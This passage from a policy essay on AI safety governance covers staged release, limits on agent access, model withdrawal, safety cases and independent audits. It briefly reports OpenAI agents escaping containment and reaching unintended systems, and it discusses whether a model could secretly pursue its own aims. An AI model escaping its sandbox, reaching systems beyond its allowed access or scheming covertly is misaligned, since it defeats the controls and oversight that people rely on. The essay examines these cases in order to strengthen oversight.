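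Two of these hazards need both approaches. OpenAI learned of its part in the July attack only after the attack had ended, too late for any response to reduce the damage, so it needed good evidence beforehand that its agents could not escape. Once they had escaped, the incident was the best source of information about why the containment had failed.

People will disagree about the estimates, especially for catastrophes that have never happened, but the rule at least shows what they disagree about. Someone who wants to release a model and learn from use might assume that a failure would be mild or that somebody would notice it quickly, and these assumptions need different evidence.

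### Hazards that nobody can sort

The rule doesn't work for a hazard nobody has imagined, because nobody can estimate how severe it would be or how long it would go unnoticed. A developer can instead apply the rule to the whole system, asking how much harm the system could do through any failure, given what it has access to. Several measures can reduce that potential harm.

One option is to release the system in stages. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that only large-scale use can settle whether a self-driving car is safe enough, but that doubt about its safety makes such use hard to justify. They would let a company begin with a small pilot if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety and the company investigates near misses and has a strong safety culture. They warn companies not to accept a low standard at the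 start in the expectation that later updates will fix the faults.

Their reasoning depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Suppose 50 kinds of dangerous event each happen about once in 100 million miles. A company that records 100 million miles of driving should expect to miss about 18 of those kinds. Together, the 18 missed kinds would produce an event about once every 5.5 million miles. A pilot fleet driving a million miles a month would encounter one about twice a year, which gives engineers time to respond, but a fleet driving 100 million miles a month would encounter about 18 a month.

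Staged release works less well for some AI hazards. A pilot at one hospital would not have caused a national shortage, because the harm depended on many agents acting together. A pilot at ten hospitals might have caused a small regional shortage, which would have been a useful warning if somebody had compared the hospitals' orders. A pilot with a few thousand vetted users probably includes nobody who wants to make a weapon, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence about misuse.

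Limits on access and autonomy reduce the damage a failure can do at any stage. An agent that can only draft orders cannot buy up a drug, whatever goes wrong with it. But the developer has to test such limits before relying on them, since OpenAI's agents reached systems nobody had meant them to reach.

A developer can stop a failure sooner if it can withdraw the model. It should practise doing so before an emergency, because a withdrawal can be incomplete. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the July breach, it at first missed one version.

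A developer can also refuse to build or release a model with certain abilities, but this works only if the harm requires those abilities. In the case covered by the external review, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that a model would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so.

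The reviewers doubt that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This happened without any concealment, because the software had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers also point out that the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to add because they make products more useful. They want such a safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

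With these measures, both approaches can help with novel hazards. A developer cannot show in advance that it has listed every hazard, but it may be able to show that an agent cannot spend more than a fixed sum, or that staff can switch off every copy within an hour. If those limits keep the worst result tolerable, the developer can learn about the remaining hazards through use. If the developer cannot show any such limit for a system that might cause a catastrophe, releasing the system in stages only postpones the full risk.

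### Who would check

A company that writes its own safety case can make it easy to satisfy. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 lets whoever writes a safety case define what "safe" means. A company could choose thresholds that its product will never cross, or record a breach and continue without fixing anything. A company that claims to learn from incidents could likewise close each incident without changing anything.

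From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and explain each way the company has failed to comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send it to the state.

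Law firms differ on what this audit covers. Levi and colleagues at Skadden think it covers the company's obligations under the whole act, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor could check whether a company follows its published safety policy but might not have to check whether it reported incidents to the state. On either reading, a company with a weak safety policy could pass the audit by following that policy.

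A yearly audit is also slow for an industry that replaces its models every few months. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire if any of its assumptions stops being true, much like a claim in a dynamic safety case. A serious incident or a major release would trigger a new review.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The best audits today reach only the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, which is not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence with standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry. The Illinois law lets each developer choose and hire its own auditor.

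California's current law does not require an audit, and the Carnegie report says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help companies find auditors and make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not give auditors access to companies' records.

Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, working one day a week for three months. They did not have access to the company's hazard analysis, if there was one, and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to release the model.

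Evaluators who work inside a company could avoid both the delay and the lack of documents. Anthropic committed to such an arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Two months later, OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators. Evaluators who are present every day could see an alert when it arrives, watch how staff respond and check that repairs work.

The evaluators' usefulness will depend on what they are allowed to do when they disagree with the company. An evaluator who sees staff ignore a breached limit needs a way to reach the board or a regulator, and the right to publish without the company's approval. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to use those rights. No law requires either company to keep its evaluators, so either could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.
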